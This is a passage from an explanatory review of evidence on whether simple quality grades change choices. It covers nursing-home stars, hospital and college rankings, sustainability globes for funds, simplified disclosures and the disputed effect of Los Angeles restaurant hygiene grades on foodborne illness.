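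When the researchers split admissions by who paid, they found that an extra star at this cut-off reduced admissions among patients not covered by Medicare by 4.6 per cent. One explanation they offer is that people paying for themselves skipped two-star homes and went somewhere better, while Medicaid residents kept entering one-star homes as before. But before the ratings came out, residents who relied on neither Medicare nor Medicaid made up similar shares of the total in homes close to the cut-off, at 22 per cent in two-star homes and 21 per cent in one-star homes. It is therefore hard to see why only the two-star homes would lose them. The researchers say they could not test the idea with their data.

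Among patients not covered by Medicare, a fourth star brought about 7.6 per cent more admissions and a fifth star about 6 per cent more, while a third star made no difference. Medicare patients responded to a third and a fourth star but not to a fifth. The non-Medicare group includes both Medicaid residents and people who pay privately, and the researchers could not reliably separate the two in the data. They suspect that private payers drove the gains from the fourth and fifth stars, which makes sense, since private payers have the widest choice of homes.

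One-star and five-star homes also serve different communities. In 2008, 15 per cent of residents in one-star homes were Black, compared with 8 per cent in five-star homes, and one-star homes were in areas with somewhat lower incomes. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes the research team as saying that potential patients of low-rated homes have fewer choices. Skilled Nursing News' *Why Getting an Extra CMS Star Can Boost a SNF's Census* (2018) reports that Perraillon interviewed administrators and was surprised to find that those at one-star homes tended to care less about their rating than those at better homes. This may be because their residents have nowhere else to go.

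This inequality can affect people's health. In *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?*, Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues (2019) studied patients who needed skilled nursing. Healthier patients might choose better-rated homes, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used changes over time in how far each postcode was from homes with different ratings. When a highly rated home becomes the nearest option, more patients from that postcode go there, whatever their health. Patients who went to higher-rated homes were less likely to die or return to hospital, and spent fewer days in the nursing home.

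Star ratings can help patients on average and still widen the gap in care between rich and poor. If private payers move to four-star and five-star nursing homes, they get safer care but take beds that Medicaid patients might have had. Perraillon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people covered by both Medicare and Medicaid were much less likely than other Medicare patients to choose a top-rated home.

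Discharge planners could narrow part of this gap by bringing the ratings to people who would never look them up. *Transition from hospital to nursing home* discusses this possibility and notes that older patients and their relatives may find quality data hard to use. However, planners cannot create good homes in poor neighbourhoods or make good homes accept Medicaid.

### A rank printed next to a score

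In the nursing-home studies, researchers had to infer how people used the measures and the stars. Hospital rankings allow a more direct comparison, because *US News & World Report* prints two summaries of the same information. Every year the magazine ranks the top 40 to 50 American hospitals in each of up to 17 specialties, and it prints each hospital's score next to its rank, as a percentage of the best hospital's score. The score is more informative than the rank because it shows whether the hospitals ranked sixth and seventh are nearly equal or far apart.

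Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, tested whether patients follow the rank or the score. He counted Medicare patients in ranked hospital departments between 1994 and 2004, which gave him 446 yearly observations, nearly half of them from California. His basic model was:

log(patients) = department effect + year effect + b × (last year's rank) + error

The department effect controls for everything permanent about a department, such as a famous name or a good location, so the analysis tests whether a department gets more patients in years when its rank is higher. Pope found that moving up one place brought about 0.9 per cent more non-emergency patients. The average department moved between five and six places a year, so the rankings changed its number of patients by about 5 per cent from year to year. Overtaking another hospital in the same state brought nearly 7 per cent more.

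Patients might simply have noticed that a department had improved, with the rank following along. So Pope added the published score to the model:

log(patients) = department effect + year effect + b × (last year's rank) + c₁ × score + c₂ × score² + c₃ × score³ + error

The squared and cubed terms let the number of patients rise quickly at some scores and slowly at others. If patients respond to quality as the score measures it, these terms should explain the changes and b should shrink towards zero. But b did not shrink, and moving up one place still brought roughly 1 per cent more patients.

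Pope illustrates this with two Californian hospitals that treat digestive disorders. In 1997 the University of California's hospital in San Francisco (UCSF) ranked sixth and its hospital in Los Angeles (UCLA) ranked seventh. A year later UCSF's score had dropped and it ranked eighth, while UCLA was still seventh. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but neither hospital changed rank. Patients who cared about the score would have responded equally both times, while those who looked only at the rank would have responded only the first time. Across Pope's sample, changes in rank affected patients' choices even after he allowed for changes in score.

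Two further checks support his conclusion. Emergency patients, who rarely choose their hospital, did not respond to the rankings. A rank that the magazine had not yet published also had no significant effect on the current year's patients, even though the statistics behind it were already one to three years old.

In the check with the score, Pope fitted the same curve for every specialty, so if heart patients respond to scores differently from cancer patients, the estimated effect of rank could include some of that difference. The result is still good evidence that people respond to the simpler of two numbers when they can see both.

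It is less clear that patients respond to the rank because it is easier to understand than the score. In a survey that Pope cites, more than 85 per cent of hospital chief executives knew about the rankings and had used them in advertising, so a patient may have seen "ranked sixth in the nation" in an advertisement and never seen the score. Pope also cannot tell whether patients or their referring doctors were responding to the rank.

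Pope's study does not compare a grade with a detailed report either, since the score is itself a composite. Patients who followed the rank were also not necessarily choosing safer care. Pope found that hospitals' reputation in a survey of doctors explained over 95 per cent of the variation in scores and death rates explained less than 1 per cent, although the magazine said that the survey, death rates and other hospital data each counted for a third of the score. Hospitals differed far more on reputation than on death rates, so reputation largely determined the total, much as routine inspections outweigh complaints in the nursing-home stars.

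### Experiments with simpler reports

Perraillon and colleagues cite a series of experiments on the format of quality reports, including *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, by Ellen Peters, Hibbard and colleagues (2007). These experiments found that people have trouble handling the many measures in a typical report card. Patients also often prefer a summary score because it takes less effort and is easier to interpret.

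These findings make it more plausible that simplification itself contributed to the response to the stars. But people may like a summary without acting on it, and participants in an experiment don't face the constraints of a real choice, such as a parent who must leave hospital within days or homes with no free beds.

Yaraghi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Online Quality Ratings Influence Patients’ Choice of Medical Providers*, show how strongly people respond to stars when no other factors interfere. They asked 949 internet users to imagine moving to a new town and choosing a family doctor. Participants saw eight pairs of doctors, and each doctor had four ratings in stars. Two came from the government and two from commercial websites, with each source rating clinical care and patients' experience of the staff.

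When a doctor's clinical rating from the government rose from two stars to four, the odds of choosing that doctor became about 3.7 times as high. If two doctors were otherwise equally attractive, about 79 per cent of people would choose the one with four stars over the one with two. No real market shows an effect close to this size. But the participants had only the stars to judge by, and fewer than 3 per cent of them were 65 or older.

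Ratings of staff and service on commercial websites had as much influence as the government's clinical ratings. Commercial ratings of doctors' medical expertise, which came from patients' reviews, raised the odds about threefold. The researchers told participants where each rating came from, and official statistics on treatment are surely better evidence of clinical skill than online reviews. Stars make these sources look alike, which may be why people gave them similar weight. The experiment cannot confirm this because nobody saw the same ratings in another format.

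The survey by Trenaman and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern to the nursing-home data. The fifth star for clinical outcomes was worth much less to people than the lower ones, and on safety they valued a four-star hospital no more than a three-star one. The researchers point to similar results from real choices in New York, where heart surgery patients avoided hospitals with bad scores but did not flock to those with good ones.

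The comparison is loose because hospitals and nursing homes differ, but it fits the idea that people in poor areas want to avoid the worst nursing homes and cannot. In the survey, anyone could choose any hospital. Respondents said they would travel an average of 185 miles further for one more star on clinical outcomes, which suggests that some of them did not consider the journey carefully.

Experiments with real choices are rarer. Prang and colleagues include one from Michigan, in which researchers encouraged a randomly selected group of people to use a report on the quality of family doctors. The encouragement led people to choose doctors with higher patient satisfaction, but it had no effect on the overall clinical quality of the doctors they chose. Prompting people makes them more likely to use a report, but they may still ignore the measures most relevant to safety.

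## Does presentation alone change choices outside health care?

A patient leaving hospital may know which nursing home has more stars and still have to take the nearest free bed. Students deciding where to apply and savers deciding where to invest have more freedom, so presentation is more likely to affect their choices. In both markets, people responded when a publisher turned already available information into a simple rank or rating. But when researchers simplified privacy notices and fund prospectuses, people made the same choices as before.

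### Ranked lists and alphabetical lists

*US News & World Report*, whose hospital rankings Pope studied, also publishes a guide that ranks American colleges by a composite score of measures such as graduation rates, academic reputation and financial resources. The magazine has at times listed some colleges alphabetically, without a rank, while still printing data on their quality and explaining how it calculates the rankings. A determined reader could have worked out roughly where an unranked college stood.

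Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that when the magazine printed ranks, a college that moved up one place received about one percentage point more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications. To separate the effect of a rank from that of real improvement, they used changes in the magazine's ranking method, which can move a college up or down even if the college itself has not changed.

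This is about as close as real markets come to comparing a detailed report with a summary grade. But the alphabetical list was an especially hard report to use, because readers had to redo the magazine's calculation to recover the ranking. Some students may have used the graduation rates to choose without working out the overall ranking. The study therefore shows only that students did not follow a ranking they would have had to calculate themselves, not that they ignored the data.

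As with the hospital rankings, a rank is easy to advertise, so part of the effect may come from students who never opened the guide. The format would still cause that part of the effect, but by helping the information reach more people rather than by making it easier to understand.

### A drop in applications at the page break

In the printed guide, the first page of each ranking ended at or just before 50th place, and colleges ranked 51st or lower appeared on later pages. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, tested whether ending up on a later page cost a college applications. They had 2,613 yearly observations of national universities and liberal arts colleges from 2004 to 2013. In simplified form, their model is:

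ln(applications) = smooth curve in rank + b × (outside the top 50) + c × ln(last year's applications) + other factors

The curve captures the gradual fall in applications as rank gets worse, and b measures any sudden drop at the page break. Estimates of b ranged from about −0.02, using all the colleges, to about −0.06, using only those near the cut-off. A college just outside the top 50 therefore received about 2 to 6 per cent fewer applications than the curve predicts. The researchers estimated that a national university in that part of the ranking lost around 800 applications a year.

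The guide printed each college's composite quality score, out of 100, along with its rank, and the score declined smoothly through 50th place. Applications showed no sudden drop at ranks 10, 25, 35, 65 or 75, but there was weak evidence of one at 100.

It is hard to tell whether students were responding to the page or to the phrase "top 50", because the two coincide. Meyer and colleagues favour the page as the explanation because they estimate a drop of about 7 per cent for 2004–2008, when more students relied on the printed guide, and about 4 per cent for 2009–2013. But the margins of error on these estimates overlap so much that the difference between them could easily be chance. The evidence for a drop is stronger for liberal arts colleges than for national universities, where the most cautious version of the test finds no significant drop.

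*Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) found that most business schools displaying a ranking on their websites made it vaguer in a way that flattered them. A school in 17th place, for example, can call itself "top 20". So even if a publisher prints only exact ranks, providers may turn them into grades with cut-offs that suit themselves.

### Globes for investment funds

In March 2016 the research company Morningstar rated more than 20,000 investment funds for sustainability, on a scale from one globe to five. An investment fund pools savers' money and spreads it across many companies. Another firm, Sustainalytics, had already used public documents to score those companies on their environmental, social and governance records. Its scores were available through services such as Bloomberg, and the funds' holdings were public too. An investor could therefore have calculated a fund's sustainability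 before 2016, but only with considerable effort.

Morningstar averaged the company scores, giving more weight to a fund's larger holdings, and ranked each fund against others of its type. The best 10 per cent got five globes, the next 22.5 per cent got four, the middle 35 per cent got three, the next 22.5 per cent got two and the worst 10 per cent got one. Each fund's web page showed the globes as a large picture, with the fund's percentile rank and raw score in smaller type beside it.

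In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) measured how much money investors then moved. In the nine months before the launch, flows were similar for funds that would later get one globe and those that would get five. Over the next 11 months, after allowing for the general trend, investors added money equal to about 4 per cent of the five-globe funds' size and withdrew about 6 per cent from one-globe funds. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings brought a total of $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and took $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds.

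Investors mostly ignored the finer detail on the same page. A fund that dropped from five globes to four lost about 0.6 per cent of its size a month, and one that dropped from two to one lost about 0.4 per cent. Funds with two, three or four globes all fared about the same. If investors had been using the percentile rank, a fund just inside the top 10 per cent would have attracted only slightly more money than one just outside. Once the researchers had accounted for the globes, neither the percentile rank nor the raw score had a detectable effect overall.

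A few investors did look at the detailed rankings. Among one-globe funds, those ranked in the bottom 3 per cent had noticeably larger outflows than the rest, which the globes alone can't explain.

Hartzmark and Sussman acknowledge that the total flows reflect publicity as well as simplicity, because Morningstar advertised the ratings heavily and the press covered them. But publicity is a poor explanation for the jumps at the cut-offs, as it was for nursing homes. The study cannot separate the effect of the globes' simplicity from the effect of their size on the page. If Morningstar had printed the percentile in huge type and the globes in small type, investors might have paid more attention to the percentile.

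Investors withdrew money from funds just below the cut-off between one and two globes, whereas nursing homes just below the cut-off between one and two stars lost no detectable share of admissions. An investor can leave a bad fund without moving house or waiting for a vacancy. This supports the view that one-star homes kept their residents partly because the residents had nowhere better to go.

Top-rated funds did not earn more. Over the 11 months, five-globe funds returned 0.16 to 0.56 percentage points a month less than one-globe funds, depending on the comparison. Most of these gaps could be due to chance, and 11 months is a short time to judge an investment. Advisor Perspectives' *Morningstar Sustainability Ratings Deliver Inferior Performance but Drive Asset Flows* (2021) also reports poor performance, and says that funds have bought more "green" shares to raise their ratings.

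Morningstar never promised that sustainable funds would earn more, so poor returns don't mean the ratings were wrong. But many people seem to have taken the ratings as a promise of higher returns. When Hartzmark and Sussman showed ratings to business students and online participants, both groups expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns and be less risky. The ratings also covered social issues and governance, but in a separate survey of 482 people, 79 per cent said sustainability referred to a company's environmental practices, and no other element got half of the responses. A safety grade could mislead in a similar way if users took it as a sign that a product was also reliable or good value.

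### Grades on food packets

Food packaging often has detailed nutrition information on the back and a summary on the front. Manufacturers must list standard information on the back but can choose what goes on the front, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, in an article introducing a randomised trial of labels in 60 supermarkets. Some front labels give separate figures for calories, fat, sugar and salt, while others give one overall mark, such as Nutri-Score's coloured letter from A to E.

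According to the article, surveys show that consumers like the idea of simplified labels, and laboratory studies suggest that the labels help people identify the healthiest products. In practice, front-of-pack labels tend to be associated with healthier purchases, but the improvements have generally been small.

There is also little evidence on these labels from real shops. Peters and Verhagen, in *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation*, searched for research on whether Nutri-Score leads people to buy healthier food. They found eight papers, only three of them based on real-life settings. The other studies may well exaggerate the effect, since people making hypothetical purchases don't have to pay for them.

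### Simpler documents that changed nothing

The strongest evidence against simplification comes from privacy notices, which tell people what a company will do with their personal data. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton had a market research firm ask people about risky sexual behaviour, a subject most people would want to keep private. Respondents were told that the survey was part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, and before answering, each saw one of six versions of a privacy notice or, in a control group, a blank screen (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*).

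All six versions described the same policy, in which the researchers reserved the right to sell the data, including to insurance companies, and said they would not keep it secure. The versions differed in how far they followed recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font. One version followed all the recommendations and another followed none.

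Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on whether people understood it, what they thought their rights were or how much they were willing to reveal. Chilton told the law school that people were "very pleased with our policy", but people who had seen only a blank screen were also satisfied.

Ben-Shahar had co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so readers might suspect him of designing a test that simplification would fail. He and Chilton worried about this too, and sent colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting data. Those colleagues would have noticed if the two had later changed their analysis to fit the results, though a sceptic could still object to the survey they chose.

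People may not have read the notices, but another experiment suggests that inattention is only part of the problem. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from the privacy policies of Facebook and Google. Some saw older, vaguer wording, and others saw newer wording that described the companies' practices much more explicitly. Participants appeared to have read the extracts closely, yet the wording made no measurable difference. Many thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even if they had seen only the vague version. They seem to have relied on what they already believed about large companies.

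Simplification has also failed to change choices where money was at stake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed funds to send investors a "Summary Prospectus" of two to four pages instead of the full legal document. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009) gave participants one document or the other and asked them to choose a portfolio of share funds and a portfolio of bond funds. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same title, the shorter document saved time but made no detectable difference to the portfolios.

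Participants' choices left room for improvement. Some funds charged a sales fee, known as a load, which matters most to someone who holds the investment only briefly. Participants did not avoid these fees even when investing for a single month. To justify their choices on returns alone, they would have had to expect their portfolio to beat the one with the lowest fees by about 24 percentage points a year.

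Ben-Shahar (2017) told a congressional committee that simplification "has been tried for decades and failed". The privacy experiments and the prospectus study support this, but it is too strong as a general claim, because simple ranks and globe ratings have shifted thousands of college applications and billions of dollars.

### When does a simpler format matter?

Students and investors were comparing options, while survey respondents saw a single privacy policy. This could explain the difference, since even a clear warning is hard to use without a better alternative. Having options to compare may be necessary for presentation to change choices, but it can't be enough, because participants in the prospectus experiment were also comparing options and the shorter document did not change what they chose.

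In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky (2022) observed people's choices to test whether they care about privacy. Many valued their privacy, but some of the same people preferred not to find out whether they were about to lose it, and a clearer notice doesn't help them.

How people use a rating does depend on whether they care about what it measures. In the globe experiment, only participants who considered environmental or social factors put more money into five-globe funds, and less into one-globe funds, than their expectations of return and risk could explain. The response to sales fees is harder to explain this way, because nearly everyone would rather keep the money. Beshears and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked the fees or been confused about them.

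Timing doesn't explain the difference either. People saw the privacy notice just before answering the questions and had the prospectus while choosing funds, yet neither document changed their decisions. The college guide comes out each September, when many students still have months to decide, but it does affect where they apply.

However, people have to come across the information without much effort. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study that tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, so rewriting it would not have reached the rest. An extra step can also discourage shoppers who say they want the information. The trade site Fi Global Insights describes experiments in which a food-scanning app made people more likely to say they would choose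 healthy food, but had no effect on what they chose in an experimental supermarket.

A better explanation for the difference is that the ranks and globes told people which option was better. A two-page prospectus is shorter than the full version, but the reader still has to compare the fund with others and decide how much the fees matter. Clear headings make a privacy notice easier to read, but most people still don't know whether the policy is unusually bad.

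| Change in presentation | Were people comparing options? | Did the simple version show which was better? | Did choices change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| College ranks instead of an alphabetical list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Globes for funds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short prospectus instead of the full one | Yes | No | No |
| Simplified privacy notice | No | No | No |

This is a pattern in only four cases, and they differ in other ways too. The ranks and globes came from well-known publishers and affected whole markets, while the short prospectus and the privacy notices were tested on small groups for a short time. "Simpler" also meant different things. A single rank gives the reader one thing to weigh up, whereas active verbs and a readable font may hardly reduce the number. Spurlino (2024) argues that regulators need a way to measure how complex privacy disclosures are before trying to simplify them.

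If the explanation is right, regulators are unlikely to influence users much by shortening a detailed report. A grade that compares providers has a better chance, but it can also lead people to choose based on differences that don't matter, as fiftieth place in the college rankings did. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the privacy experiment with the same terrible policy and showing some respondents a large F next to it, along with the grades of other companies' policies.

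## Did restaurant hygiene grades make food safer?

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of simple disclosure. Since January 1998, health inspectors in Los Angeles County have given every restaurant they inspect a card to put in its window, usually with a letter from A to C. Ben-Shahar told Congress that simplification had failed, but according to *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), he had earlier treated restaurant grades as an exception.

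A grade could raise inspection scores, change where people spend their money or prevent illness, and it could do one of these without the others. In Los Angeles, scores rose and customers probably did respond. But the most famous claim, that grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, now looks doubtful.

### From an inspection to a letter

An inspector in Los Angeles starts at 100 and takes off a fixed number of points for each fault. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the study behind the 20 per cent claim, lists some of the deductions: 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with all three faults scores 90, which is still an A. Scores in the 80s get a B and scores in the 70s a C. Below 70, the card shows the score instead of a letter.

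New York instead adds points for each fault, so a low score is good, and 13 points or fewer earn an A. *Fudging the Nudge* mentions a newspaper reporter who asked an inspector to score his home kitchen, which got 77 points.

In Louisville, a score of 85 earned an A and a score of 84 a C. The city had required 93 for an A until the end of 2010, then lowered the cut-off to 90 and later to 85 during 2011. A restaurant that scored 86 throughout, with no critical faults, would have gained an A that year without improving its hygiene. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a restaurant with two lesser faults and a serious one got a better grade (B) than one with three lesser faults (C), according to *Fudging the Nudge*.

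### What else changed in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had scored its restaurants for years before 1998, but diners saw almost none of the results. The grade cards made this information much more visible as well as simpler, and the county made many other changes at the same time.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce letter grades. The county also hired 20 more inspectors, closed restaurants at three times the previous rate, rotated inspectors so that they did not get too familiar with owners, opened a complaints hotline and required managers to be certified in food handling. California introduced new rules on food temperatures at almost the same time. Ho lists these changes to show that even a real improvement in Los Angeles could not safely be credited to the grades.

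### Inspection scores

The average hygiene score in Los Angeles rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998. Most of the rise came from changes to the scoring rather than from the grades. In July 1997 the county stopped inspectors from deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which Jin and Leslie estimate raised scores by about 8 points. Another scoring change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie attribute a further 4.4 points to the grades where restaurants had to display them.

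This estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after January 1998. Every restaurant inspected from then on received a card, so the county had no ungraded inspections to compare with. Jin and Leslie allowed for the two changes in scoring, but anything else that raised scores that winter, such as the television report, could account for part of the 4.4 points.

Scores may also have risen because inspectors became more lenient. Before the grades, scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie think inspectors probably overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A, as a professor might bump up a student who has just missed the top grade. They consider this much more likely than the alternative, that managers aimed for 90 and stopped there because a higher score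 earned nothing extra.

To find out whether kitchens had really improved, researchers looked at faults that an inspector would find hard to ignore, such as broken ventilation, poor lighting and damaged walls. If one inspector let these pass, the next might ask why. Points lost for such faults fell by about 19 per cent. This is decent evidence that some restaurants spent money on repairs, though it does not show that they cooked food properly.

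Ho then examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places, concentrating on San Diego and New York. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Inspectors there score fairly consistently, but nearly all restaurants now get an A, so diners learn little from the grade. In an earlier survey, state health officials had already complained that "all grades go toward 'A' through pressure on inspectors".

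New York's grades did vary, but a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. Ho suspects that the city's scoring rules were so complicated that inspectors had trouble applying them consistently. Newspapers had also reported signs that scores were clustering on the better side of the grade cut-offs.

Inspectors' scores can differ widely even where restaurants don't get letter grades. *Fudging the Nudge* cites research on 190 Tennessee inspectors, each with at least 100 visits, whose average scores ranged from 69 to 92. On the Los Angeles scale, the most generous inspector's average would be an A and the harshest inspector's would fall below a C. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in hygiene, since the inspectors covered different restaurants.

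### What customers spent

Jin and Leslie used sales-tax records to measure quarterly revenue from 1996 to 1998 for the 57 per cent of the county's restaurants with usable records. These restaurants' average hygiene scores were close to those of the full group. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did.

After grade cards were introduced, revenue at restaurants that had to display them rose by 5.7 per cent for those with an A and 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C. For the average restaurant, with sales of about $260,000 a year, an A increased revenue by nearly $15,000 a year.

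The spending data are stronger evidence than the rise in scores. Inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so some restaurants got their cards months before others, and those still waiting served as a comparison group. If the television report had changed how much people ate out, it should have affected both groups. An inspector's leniency also doesn't affect spending directly, though it may send customers to the wrong restaurant.

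The evidence from New York is less direct. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues studied the city's grading policy in *What a Difference a Grade Makes* and concluded that such policies have important effects on the level and mix of public revenue. Grades could have these effects by changing restaurant sales, which the city taxes, or the number of violations, for which it collects fines.

None of this shows that diners needed a letter rather than a number. Before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, diners saw no score when choosing a restaurant, so a card showing "94" might have worked just as well. San Francisco has tried to make hygiene scores more visible without requiring a sign, by helping the review website Yelp show them. The scores were already on the health department's site, but the blog post *Dai and Luca (2018) on Restaurant Hygiene Scores* (2020) points out that people don't usually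 visit that site when ordering food.

### When restaurants can choose whether to post

In theory, a regulator may not need to make restaurants display their grades. The best restaurants will post an A to stand out. Customers will then suspect any restaurant that doesn't post its grade, so restaurants with a B will post theirs to show that they are not worse, and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it works fully, only the worst restaurants have a reason to hide their grades.

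Los Angeles County allows a partial test of whether display had to be compulsory, because each of its 88 cities could decide whether to require it. Jin and Leslie estimate that the grade cards raised hygiene scores by 3.25 points where display was optional, not much less than the 4.4 points where it was compulsory. However, most cities made display compulsory within a year, and owners in cities where it was still optional may have been preparing for the change.

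Customers in these cities did not seem to avoid restaurants that displayed no grade. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3 per cent in revenue, but the figures for those with a B or C were not reliably different. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so diners who saw no card assumed the inspector had not visited yet.

Maricopa County made grades optional in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade online. They attribute this partly to *countersignalling*, in which a restaurant with a good enough reputation stays silent because advertising its quality would suggest a need to prove it. If they are right, a restaurant without a grade may be very good or very bad, and diners can't tell which. A publisher that wants a grade to warn people should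 therefore not let providers choose whether to display it.

### The 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions

In 1997 Los Angeles County had 405 hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food. In 1998, the first year of grades, it had 351, a fall of 13 per cent. Admissions for the same illnesses rose by 3 per cent in the rest of California, and admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 3 per cent in Los Angeles.

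Jin and Leslie used both comparisons at once. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(admissions) = area and illness effect + time effect + β × graded + γ × (graded × foodborne) + error

"Graded" is the share of an area's people living where grades applied, and "foodborne" is 1 for illnesses from food and 0 for other digestive disorders. The effect of grades on foodborne illness is γ. The estimate of γ for compulsory display is −0.22, which means a fall of about 20 per cent, since e^−0.22 is about 0.80.

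The result was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since it appeared. In 61 per cent of the local debates they identified, somebody cited the fall in illness as a reason for grading.

Ho and colleagues came across the mistake while planning a randomised trial of a grading system they had designed for Seattle and the surrounding King County. They assumed that grades cut illness by a fifth. When they calculated how many hospital admissions they would need to detect such an effect, they found that admissions varied too much from year to year. They wondered why the effect had been so easy to detect in Los Angeles.

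### The salmonella outbreak

Jin and Leslie's hospital data ran from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009, and added cases of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities, which far outnumber hospital admissions. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original data began.

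The main source of the salmonella outbreak appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Cases of the strain linked to eggs had risen by 700 to 1,782 per cent over six years in five southern counties, including Los Angeles. Producers responded by testing for salmonella and vaccinating hens, and cases fell. There was no similar fall in northern California because it had no such outbreak. Salmonella made up 61 per cent of the hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Jin and Leslie's data, a large enough share to determine whether the total rose or fell.

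Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 3.9 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and by 8.3 in Orange County. One county in one year is a poor comparison, so it is not credible that grades caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000, as a simple difference-in-differences would imply. But the fall in Orange County does show that the Los Angeles rate could have fallen without grades.

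Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of southern California, as if counties there had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy in those years, but the model still produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the model. It used separate trends for foodborne illness and other digestive disorders in Los Angeles but a single trend for both everywhere else. This was a problem because foodborne admissions were falling while admissions for the other disorders were rising. Here are the changes in the logarithm of admissions after January 1998, with the rest of southern California as the comparison.

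| | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of grades, which is close to zero. The original model in effect replaced both figures for southern California with their average, −0.05. As a result, foodborne illness seemed to have fallen by an extra 0.15 in Los Angeles, while other disorders seemed to have risen by an extra 0.14, so grades appeared to have an effect of about −0.28.

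With all of California as the comparison, correcting this flaw alone cuts the estimated fall from about 27 per cent to about 18 per cent in Ho and colleagues' version of the data, and the fall remains statistically significant. The fall disappears when they compare Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, or when they add campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie had left out. The dispute is therefore mainly about which places make a fair comparison.

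### The reply and the rejoinder

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They reported that the fall was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They said this might be because the policy had spilled over into neighbouring counties, for example if a restaurant chain had cleaned up all its kitchens in the region.

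In their rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected model's results are more trustworthy, then add data from 1993 and 1994. Relative to northern California, hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles rose roughly 28 per cent from 1993 to 1994, so trends in the two regions already differed before the grades were introduced.

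The same estimates slightly support Jin and Leslie. The gap with northern California was still about 35 per cent in 1997 and had vanished in 1998, when the grades arrived, rather than fading gradually as the outbreak receded. But admissions in the rest of southern California followed almost the same path, so the timing supports the grades only if they protected the whole region.

That is hard to believe, because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Handan-Nader and Ho also point out that the apparent effect was just as large across the region within the first three months of 1998. For about 85 per cent of that period, by Jin and Leslie's own count, Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a card. The grades could hardly have cut illness two counties away when most restaurants did not have them. A safer egg supply could have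 cut illness across the region, and no other major cause of food poisoning with comparable earlier trends showed a 20 per cent drop.

Jin and Leslie have shown that hospital admissions fell by more in Los Angeles than in the north of the state. Their critics have shown that this is not good evidence for grades, because admissions fell just as much in a neighbouring area without them. Grades may still have prevented some illness. A 5 per cent reduction would have meant about 20 fewer admissions a year in Los Angeles, where the annual total ranged from 309 to 431 between 1995 and 1999. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which don't depend on the hospital data.

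### Evidence on illness from other cities

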